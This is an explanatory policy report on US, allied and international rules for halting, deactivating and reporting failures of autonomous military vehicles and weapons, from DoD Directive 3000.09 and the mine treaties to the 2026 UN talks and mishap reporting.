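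Human review works best when there is little to review. If an AI tool changes 4,000 lines of code in a day and a careful reviewer reads 200 an hour, the review takes 20 hours, and the reviewer will be tempted to skim. If the safety-critical code is a separate monitor of 1,000 lines, one person can read all of it in five hours, and most changes to the driving software won't change the monitor.

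## What do military policy and international law require?

The US Army requires a redundant emergency stop on every ground vehicle under test, but the rules for vehicles in service are less uniform. The main US policy on military autonomy covers weapons and deals more with ending an attack than halting a vehicle. The strictest treaty limits on how long a weapon may stay live without human control apply to mines. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to draft an international instrument.

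### Which vehicles the US directive covers

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers weapons, including armed vehicles, from design to use in combat, but excludes unarmed platforms, mines and cyber capabilities.

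A self-driving supply truck therefore falls outside the directive, even if it weighs 20 tons and works among soldiers. The directive applies if a unit mounts an automated turret on the truck, though the brakes and driving software may be unchanged. The drone boats in the June 2025 towing accident were probably unarmed, in which case the directive did not cover them.

Even for an armed vehicle, the directive's aim is narrower than general safety. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive defines failure broadly, including jamming, spoofing, poor communications, software errors and human mistakes, but it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission. A crash caused by an armed vehicle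 halting on a dark road is not an engagement, and for hazards of this kind the directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882, the military's system-safety standard.

### The rule for ending an engagement

An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

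Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack radar vehicles inside a square 5 kilometres wide during the next 20 minutes. When the time runs out, the drone has found a radar vehicle but has not yet fired. It may ask its operator for more time, and if she grants another ten minutes, it can continue. If the enemy is jamming the link, her answer cannot arrive, and the drone must break off because it may not continue without her input. The same rule applies if the radar vehicle drives out of the square.

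This works like an automatic stop, but it stops only the attack. The drone is still flying afterward and may still carry a live warhead, and the directive doesn't specify whether it should then circle, return, land or crash. Likewise, an armed ground robot would comply with the rule if it ended its engagement and kept driving, but not if it braked to a halt and kept firing.

The weapon also has to be able to tell whether it is within its limits. Spoofed satellite signals could lead the drone to attack a target outside the square. The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. These tests should reveal the vulnerability of a drone that relies on satellite navigation alone, if the testers try to spoof its signals.

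The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a lost communications link. If communications failed, the 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already chosen. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide for designers contains much the same rule, but as guidance. Under the 2023 version, a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials.

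### What the directive requires for deactivation

The operator's controls must be easy for a trained person to understand, give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Senior officials must check all three before they approve an autonomous weapon for use. Clear feedback can help prevent mode confusion like that described in one account of the 2003 Patriot shootings.

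The deactivation requirement calls for a procedure but sets no standard for the result. It doesn't specify a maximum response time or require a second radio path. An operator could follow a clear procedure while a jammed vehicle received none of her commands. The requirement also covers only trained operators, so it doesn't provide a stop button for a bystander or a towboat captain with a runaway drone behind him. Because it refers to "system functions", an operator might be able to switch off automatic targeting while the driving software keeps running.

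The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, set a broader requirement, and the directive applies them to AI in weapons. The "governable" principle requires engineers to build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that proposed the principles in 2019, had referred to "human or automated" disengagement. The adopted wording doesn't specify who or what must disengage the system, so an automatic stop could satisfy it.

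A person or a monitoring system still has to notice the unintended behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three of them did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, since the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The projects also included surveillance and planning tools, so the figure does not describe autonomous vehicles in particular.

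The audit also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so a designer may have to follow it before the Pentagon has finished carrying it out.

### Whether a person must approve each shot

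The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve such weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. They may exercise that judgment well before the shot, for example by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined.

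The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts several groups of weapons, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking incoming objects such as missiles, when the attack is too fast or too large to handle otherwise. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles, so a turret that protects a robot truck from drones could qualify.

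For these operator-supervised weapons, the directive comes closest to requiring an override that works in time. It defines them as weapons whose operators can intervene and end engagements, even when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose a turret fires two seconds after it detects a target and again every two seconds. An operator who needs 3.12 seconds to react, the average in one of the driving experiments, would be too late to stop the first shot but could prevent the second. That may be acceptable when the turret fires bullets at a small drone over an empty field, but not if the first shot could bring down a friendly aircraft.

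The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the design rules, so the weapon must still be able to end its engagements and the operator must still have a way to deactivate it. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises, so an armed prototype can take part in a trial before it is approved for operational use.

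Military practice may be stricter than the directive. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But the same report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. If that happens, it will matter more whether those people can stop an action in time.

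### The dispute over the directive

Campaigners and the Pentagon broadly agree that the 2023 revision changed little. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that it did not radically alter the original policy, and the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the policy's core as unchanged. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because it added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

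Sources disagree about whether an internal policy is enough. Human Rights Watch accepts that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows it is serious about having rules, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. It wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and controls the rest. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) goes further, arguing that the directive's revision seems designed to make such weapons easier to deploy.

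The Pentagon bases its case on testing, legal review and approval by senior officials. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the policy, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one purpose of the update was to make its language clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon. Clear rules are useful in practice because an engineer who knows that reviewers will ask how an operator deactivates a weapon is more likely to design for deactivation from the start.

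Outsiders have little way to judge how well the reviews work. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the policy lets the department field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law", but would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew exactly when a weapon breaks off an attack could exploit that knowledge. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, or how many designs it has sent back, without revealing how any of them work.

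The critics have the stronger argument about stopping. The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, and its deactivation rule sets no measurable standard. A treaty would be harder to abandon but not necessarily more precise, because governments often reach agreement by keeping the text vague.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue it and required an annual review. This is the directive's first fixed revision schedule, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

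The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and by early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have done so privately, as it did with the April targeting doctrine, which became known only when Bloomberg reviewed a copy. The 2023 text is still the latest public version, and nothing public shows what a new one would require for deactivation.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the new directive might say. It calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". That action could be deactivating the system, but it could also be updating its software a week later. If the new directive adopted this definition unchanged, it would be less specific than the 2020 principle, which refers to disengaging and deactivating systems.

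The memorandum also requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier who switches off a vehicle during a dispute. But a manufacturer that discovered a dangerous braking fault might have to find an official who could approve a halt before it could stop the fleet remotely. The contract could avoid this delay by naming a duty officer who can give approval at any hour.

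The speed of the rewrite worried some members of Congress. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that enemies might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

Congress may set its own requirements. Liang reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The bill would thus require a means of stopping a weapon as well as a procedure for doing so, although manual control would still depend on a working link. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports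 that the House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but would extend the directive to mission planning.

The Pentagon is reorganising how it develops and uses drones. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) calls for a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If no new directive is issued before then, the command will start under rules from 2023.

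### How NATO, Britain and China approach stopping

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, and its principle of governability closely follows the American one. AI applications must allow people to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when the applications show unintended behaviour. The words "such as" make this slightly looser than the American principle, because a member state could choose a different step, for instance reducing the system's speed. That flexibility may be useful for vehicles that are unsafe to halt abruptly.

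Both principles apply when a system behaves in an unintended way, but people may also need to stop a vehicle that is working as intended. For example, if a ceasefire begins while an armed robot is driving towards its target, neither principle clearly requires that anyone be able to recall the robot.

British policy covers this situation better, at least in general terms. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires clearly defined means of human control throughout the life of an AI system. It also opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 rulebook, JSP 936, turns the ministry's principles into instructions for defence projects. However, the principles do not list deactivation as a separate requirement, and "context-appropriate" is almost as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels".

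China uses the clearest language about stopping a weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

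China's paper is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. A weapon that nobody can terminate might therefore fall outside the category because it does not learn, although it would not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either. Very few militaries would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban limited to such weapons would barely restrict them. The paper is also a negotiating position and provides no evidence of how Chinese engineers design their vehicles.

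### The duty to call off an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

One of these precautions comes close to a duty to stop. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the attack would probably cause excessive civilian harm. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

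The pilot of a crewed aircraft can turn away after seeing a school bus arrive. If an autonomous drone is out of contact, its commanders might not learn about the bus in time. It is debatable whether the duty then requires a link that works throughout the attack, or whether commanders can meet it by choosing a time and place where civilians are unlikely to appear. The second reading seems workable for a five-minute attack on a warship at sea, but it is much less convincing for a drone that searches for targets over a town for three hours.

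The duty concerns attacks, so it does not govern an unarmed truck that loses its link on a supply route.

### Mines that must become harmless

For more than a century, treaties have dealt with weapons that act without an operator. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid naval mines, and some drifted and sank civilian ships after the fighting. In response, states signed a convention at The Hague in 1907 that forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

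The hour works like a long watchdog timer that starts when control ends. In a 2-knot current, a mine can drift 2 nautical miles before it has to be harmless. The rule doesn't specify a mechanism, so a designer could use a clock or a plug that dissolves in seawater and floods the mine.

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets more exact limits for land mines. It has separate rules for remotely delivered mines, such as those dropped by aircraft or fired by artillery, because soldiers cannot easily record where each one lands. No more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work.

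If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, but no more than ten may still function after 120. Let *f* be the probability that the backup fails in a mine that did not destroy itself. The two limits then require

0.10 × *f* ≤ 0.001, so *f* ≤ 0.01.

The backup has to work in at least 99 per cent of these mines. The combined reliability of 99.9 per cent is the same as US test ranges require of flight termination systems. The protocol reaches it in a similar way, with two mechanisms that should not share a cause of failure. The battery makes a good backup because it runs down without any command.

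The protocol is looser for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. States have to fit them with a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no fixed percentages.

### How far the mine rules apply to vehicles

Neither treaty requires an autonomous vehicle to halt. The limits in Amended Protocol II apply to anti-personnel mines dropped by a drone, but not to the drone itself. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A robot that parks beside a road and detonates when a truck passes might fit this definition. It probably would not if an operator detonated it by radio, though other parts of the protocol could apply.

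At sea, the closest parallel is an explosive drone boat that loses its link and drifts. If it would explode on contact with a ship, it is as dangerous as a drifting mine, and one can reasonably argue that the 1907 rule should apply to it. But the diplomats in 1907 were thinking of contact mines, and a boat with an engine and a navigation system may not count as one and might instead resemble a torpedo that has missed its target.

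The mine rules are still useful models for armed vehicles because they separate disarming a weapon from halting or destroying it. For example, an armed ground robot might disarm itself after an hour without contact. An enemy could cause this by jamming its communications, but the crew could arm the robot again, which they couldn't do if it had destroyed itself.

It is also harder to decide when control ends for a vehicle than for a drifting mine. A sailor who drops a mine overboard has plainly given up control of it. But if an autonomous boat loses its link while following a route that its operator approved, the operator could argue that her instructions still control it. A treaty for vehicles could avoid this argument by counting the time limit from the last valid heartbeat signal.

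### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the mine protocol. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so they were never likely to produce a rule on unarmed vehicles. In a 2018 working paper for the talks, however, the United States argued that weapons able to destroy or deactivate themselves may reduce harm to civilians. In 2023, the group of government experts that leads the discussions agreed that states should, when necessary, limit how long, where and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates.

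The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements that could form the basis of an international instrument but does not settle whether that instrument should be binding. Before the convention's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch urged governments in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to turn these elements into a binding protocol within a year.

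The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without adopting any rule on deactivation. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Any wording on deactivation in the experts' report is therefore not yet binding.

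About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

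The convention requires consensus among its 128 parties, so a single government can block a protocol. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Many governments did this for anti-personnel mines. They thought Amended Protocol II was too weak, so they negotiated a complete ban outside the convention in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set a clear standard for deactivation, but it might not bind the countries that build many of the vehicles.

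## Who must be told when a vehicle halts?

The operator needs to know about a halt within seconds, and anyone who might collide with the vehicle needs to know almost as quickly. The commander and the recovery team come next, while safety investigators, the manufacturer and lawmakers can wait days or months. Binding rules cover only some of these notifications. Under the Pentagon's main accident-reporting rule, a halt that causes no injury or damage may not need a formal report.

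### What the operator's alert should contain

For armed vehicles, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires clear feedback on the weapon's status but sets no deadline for it. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so a prompt alert from a supply truck is good practice but is required only if the purchase contract or another rule demands it.

A vehicle that has lost its link cannot report its own halt, so the operator's console has to raise the alarm when the vehicle's messages stop. The console can show only the last information it received, so the alert should include the time of the last confirmed position. A boat that last reported its position three hours ago and could be drifting at up to 2 knots in any direction may be anywhere within 6 nautical miles of that position, an area of 113 square nautical miles.

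| Item | Example | Why people need it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | 400 metres north of the bridge, confirmed at 14:05 | They know where to look and how old the information is |
| Cause | Lost link | Other vehicles nearby may be about to stop too |
| Current mode | Halted, autonomy still on | The operator knows what the controls will do |
| Weapon state | Loaded, firing circuit off | The recovery team knows what it has to make safe |
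| Restart | Will drive on if the link returns | Nobody starts work in front of the wheels |
| Approach | Stay 100 metres away | People nearby can act on it at once |

Each status item needs "unknown" as a possible entry. If the console still shows "firing circuit off" ten minutes after the link failed, a recovery team may trust information that is no longer true. "Unknown since 14:05" is more accurate, and it fits the Pentagon's guidance that operators should treat a vehicle in an unverified state as unsafe.

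A person also has to make the final judgement about whether it is safe to approach the vehicle. The vehicle can report that its brakes are on, its weapon is disarmed and its restart is locked, but it usually cannot detect whether an enemy drone is watching or a mine is beside the road.

All six items might fit into 100 bytes when coded, which would take less than a tenth of a second to send at 9,600 bits per second. Even a slow radio can therefore send the weapon state with the other items.

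### Drivers and soldiers nearby

US federal rules for commercial trucks require a driver who stops on the road to switch on the hazard lights immediately and put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. An uncrewed truck has no one to put these devices out. The rules exempt transport by the federal government, so they do not apply to Army trucks. State traffic law or the Army's own rules may still require a warning.

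Lights on the halted truck can warn approaching drivers. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 70 metres to stop, so the lights have to be visible from well beyond that distance. Where a bend or the top of a hill hides the truck, an escort vehicle or a soldier further back may be the only effective warning.

For soldiers on foot, the warning depends mostly on their unit's procedures and on what the vehicle displays. A light on its body could show whether it is driving itself, halted but able to restart, or locked. This works even when jamming blocks the radio. Units further along the route also need a radio message, because their own vehicles may soon meet the same obstacle or jammer.

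### Lights and shapes at sea

Under the international collision regulations, a vessel is "not under command" when some exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring as the rules require, so that it cannot get out of the way of another vessel. It signals this at night with two red lights, one above the other, visible from every direction, and by day with two black balls in a vertical line. A power-driven vessel under way must keep clear of it.

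The regulations apply to warships as well as merchant ships, and their definition of a vessel does not mention a crew. If a vessel's special construction prevents it from complying fully, a government can adjust the number or position of its lights, but they must follow the rules as closely as possible. A large drone boat that idles in a shipping lane and cannot respond to commands would therefore normally have to show the signal.

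Many of the Navy's current drone boats are exempt from this duty because they are too small. Vessels under 12 metres don't have to show these lights and shapes unless they are engaged in diving operations. The GARC, for example, is 5 metres long.

The exemption is reasonable for a fishing dinghy, whose crew can wave or shine a torch, but it suits an uncrewed boat badly. A drifting boat still counts as under way, so at night it must show the ordinary lights of a power-driven vessel. Those lights suggest that it can manoeuvre, so an approaching ship may wait for it to give way. A small drone boat can choose to show the two red lights, which would be good practice wherever there is other traffic.

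The boat can be hard to see. Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, who commands a Navy division that operates GARCs, told Keenan that "the first difficult part is spotting the USV", or unmanned surface vessel. She was talking about allied warships training to defend themselves against her boats. The crew of a merchant ship would have less reason to look for one.

Radio can reach further than a small lamp. The Automatic Identification System, or AIS, broadcasts a vessel's identity and position, and one of its standard status settings is "not under command". The treaty that requires AIS on larger merchant ships exempts warships, so whether a naval drone boat broadcasts usually depends on national policy. Even if the boat has lost all power, the operator can also warn ships by voice radio and ask the coastguard to issue a navigational warning.

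### The transponder code and the call to air traffic control

A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that answers radar signals with a four-digit code. In the United States, code 7400 means that a drone has lost its control link. Separate codes indicate a failed voice radio (7600) and a general emergency (7700).

According to the FAA's instructions to air traffic controllers, a drone may transmit code 7400, so not every drone is required to do so. When controllers see the code, they must find out which lost-link procedure the drone is following and coordinate with others so that the drone can carry it out. The requirements therefore fall mainly on the controllers.

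Controllers need the drone's crew to tell them where it will go and how much fuel it has, because the code shows neither. FAA authorisations for government drones normally require the pilot to notify a named air traffic facility immediately and state what the aircraft is expected to do. The pilot can do this by telephone, which does not depend on the failed link to the aircraft.

These arrangements apply to military drones flying in ordinary US airspace under an FAA authorisation. Inside a military range, the crew may notify range control instead. Over the high seas, international civil aviation rules do not directly bind military aircraft, though governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones. A military drone may fly there without transmitting a transponder signal, since the signal would also help an enemy find it. The Triton that disappeared over the Persian Gulf in 2026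 did transmit the lost-link code, so the code is also used outside the United States.

Small drones often have no transponder, and the crew's call may be the only warning that other pilots get.

### Warning people without helping the enemy

A flashing light that warns passing drivers about a stranded truck can also guide an enemy drone to it. An encrypted message to the commander and the recovery team can avoid this problem, but people outside the force cannot receive it. They may be in the most danger because they do not expect the vehicle to be there.

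On a training range or a public road in peacetime, there is little reason to hide a halted vehicle, so it should use every signal it has. Near the front, the vehicle might stay dark until a sensor detects someone close by, then turn on a dim light or play a short spoken warning. This reveals less than a beacon that flashes all night, but the sensor may mistake an enemy soldier for a bystander. A short-range warning is also not enough on a road that civilians still use, because a driver at 20 metres per second needs the warning at least 70 metres away.

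The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines offers a compromise by letting a state delay a warning but not withhold it altogether. If a state can no longer watch over its anchored mines, it has to notify shipowners of the danger zone "as soon as military exigencies permit" and tell other governments through diplomatic channels. The same rule for vehicles would let a commander keep a stranded boat's position secret while a recovery team was on its way, but would require the commander to warn ships if the team gave up.

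The warning can also give an area instead of the vehicle's exact position. Telling ships to avoid a circle 5 nautical miles wide protects them without showing the enemy exactly where the vehicle is, as long as the ships have room to go around the circle.

### Vehicles that cross a border

The 1907 duty covers mines, and no treaty sets a general procedure for a government whose drone or boat strays into another state. The closest precedent is the Corfu Channel case. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania should have warned them, because it must have known about the minefield. The judgment concerned a danger in a state's own waters. One can reasonably extend it to a government that knows its armed boat is drifting towards a foreign port, but the court did not decide that question.

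The Vienna Document of 2011, an agreement on military transparency among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, contains a more direct commitment. A state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should promptly give the other members the information it has. The members include Ukraine, Estonia, Russia and the United States. The commitment is political, not legal, so a government that stays silent breaks it without violating a treaty.

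A written diplomatic note is too slow for the first warning. A drone flying towards a border 30 kilometres away at 180 kilometres per hour will reach it in ten minutes. In May 2026, a fighter shot down the stray Ukrainian drone about a quarter of an hour after it entered Estonia. A stray drone's owner should telephone the neighbour's air defence headquarters with the drone's position, heading, remaining fuel and whether it carries explosives. This helps the neighbour protect its people and lowers the risk that a hostile neighbour will mistake an accident for an attack.

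### Whether a halt counts as a mishap

The US military calls an accident a mishap. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019. Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, still listed it as the governing instruction in May 2026.

The first step is to determine whether the event caused death, injury, illness or property damage, and whether that outcome was unintended. If either answer is no, there was no mishap and the procedure ends. The unit should then "consider" treating the event as a near miss, under any guidance its service has issued. A near miss is an undesired event that would have caused harm or loss under slightly different circumstances.

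It is therefore not a mishap when a truck brakes safely on a road, or when a boat idles and is towed away undamaged. The drone boats that idled in May 2025 seem to fit this description, even though sailors warned afterwards of potential loss of life. The Navy can require reports of near misses under its own rules, but the department-wide instruction does not require it to.

If there was harm, the cost or the worst injury determines the class. The dollar figures in the 2011 instruction are out of date because the Pentagon raised them in October 2019.

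| Class | Damage printed in the 2011 instruction | Damage after the 2019 increase | Injury that also qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | $2.5 million | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $500,000 | $600,000 | Permanent partial disability, or three people in hospital |
| C | $50,000 | $60,000 | At least one lost working day |
| D | $20,000 | $25,000 | Another recordable injury |

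The instruction is inconsistent about destroyed drones. Its definition of Class A includes any destroyed aircraft except drones under 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Elsewhere, it states that a destroyed drone of any size is not Class A unless the cost or injuries reach the threshold. The loss of a large drone worth $1.5 million could therefore be Class A under one passage and Class B under the other.

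Several exemptions also matter for autonomous vehicles. Damage from direct enemy action is exempt, so if a software fault halts a robot and an enemy drone then destroys it, safety investigators may never learn of the fault. Expected damage during an authorised test is also exempt. So are contractor mishaps in which military personnel were not directly supervising the contractor's employee, which could exclude some accidents during company-run trials.

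The deadlines range from eight hours to 45 days. If a civilian dies, or at least three people including a civilian need hospital treatment, the department must notify the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours. It must report a serious accident to the Pentagon's explosives safety board within 24 hours if explosives were present, even if they did not go off. It must report other Class A mishaps to the Pentagon's central safety office within 45 days. A collision involving a boat with a warhead may therefore require a much faster report than the same collision without one.

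### What the manufacturer learns

When a Class A or B mishap is related to a system's design or use, the programme office that manages the purchase and upkeep of that type of vehicle must analyse the hazards and recommend changes. The services must also share mishap data about similar equipment with one another and with the Coast Guard. The manufacturer will usually hear about a fault through the programme office or under its contract.

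The Department of Defense protects investigators' deliberations, and statements given under a promise of confidentiality, from release outside safety channels. This encourages operators to admit mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, but it can also limit what manufacturers or the public learn about why those mistakes happened.

The larger gap concerns halts that cause no damage, because the duty to analyse hazards does not cover them and the duty to share refers to mishap data. One company's software may run on vehicles in several services, so a fault that stops a Navy boat harmlessly could stop an Army truck on a railway crossing. A contract can close this gap by requiring the unit and the manufacturer to exchange the log of every unplanned stop.

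In civil aviation, an event can be reportable even if it causes no damage. A US form reproduced in OMB.report's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports* covers control-link losses long enough to trigger a mitigation response and unexpected deployments of a flight termination system. However, other civil rules are as limited as the military one. For ordinary small drones, the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Safety event reporting* requires a report within ten days only after a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

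British military aviation rules are stricter about near misses than the Pentagon's instruction. The Military Aviation Authority, the Ministry of Defence's air safety regulator, requires units to report occurrences that could have endangered people as well as those that harmed them. Units would probably have to report a drone that lost its link and crossed other aircraft's routes on the way home. The rule applies only to aviation, but the principle would transfer easily to trucks and boats.

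### What Congress hears

Recent defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set US military policy, require notice about autonomous weapons. Under the act for 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* notes that the act for 2026 adds legal reviews to those reports.

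The same section of the 2026 act requires notice when the Pentagon waives the directive. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration.

All three provisions concern policy or permission to use a weapon, and none requires notice of a malfunction. They would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress if an approved armed boat stalled in a shipping lane or a whole fleet stopped at once. They do not cover unarmed vehicles.

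Members of Congress can still ask questions, but a 2026 reorganisation may slow informal warnings. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that every part of the department must now clear its drone-related plans with one office before contacting lawmakers. This could prevent contradictory briefings, but it also gives the office responsible for fielding drones quickly some control over when Congress hears that one has failed.

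Congress could use either of two bills to require reports of malfunctions. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the first, *S. 4697*, in June 2026 to set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons. The second is the defence bill for 2027, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiations on it as still under way. Limiting the requirement to injuries, weapon malfunctions and faults that stop several vehicles together would keep the number of reports manageable.

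### Who is responsible for uncrewed systems in the US

The Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS) is the office that clears contacts with Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created it in a memo dated 29 June 2026, and it reports to his deputy, Stephen Feinberg. It oversees how the military develops, buys, fields and maintains small drones, drone boats, ground robots and the software that guides them, and it can stop a system from being fielded. It shares responsibility for underwater vehicles with the Pentagon's submarine manager.

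Larger aircraft and the Navy's medium unmanned surface vessel remain with the services. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* puts the limit for aircraft at about 1,300 pounds. A stalled GARC therefore falls under the new office, while an MQ-9 that has lost its link remains the Air Force's responsibility. In both cases, the unit operating the vehicle still has to deal with the immediate danger.

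MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* reports that the office can set and enforce joint technical standards. The office could use this power to require every vehicle to send the same basic alert, so that a towboat captain or an Army recovery team would not need to learn each manufacturer's format.

The Pentagon's independent testing office has been cut from 126 civilian jobs to 30 and was watching only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track purchasing route, according to a GAO report cited by Military Times. With fewer outside observers, oversight depends more on units and companies reporting their own failures.

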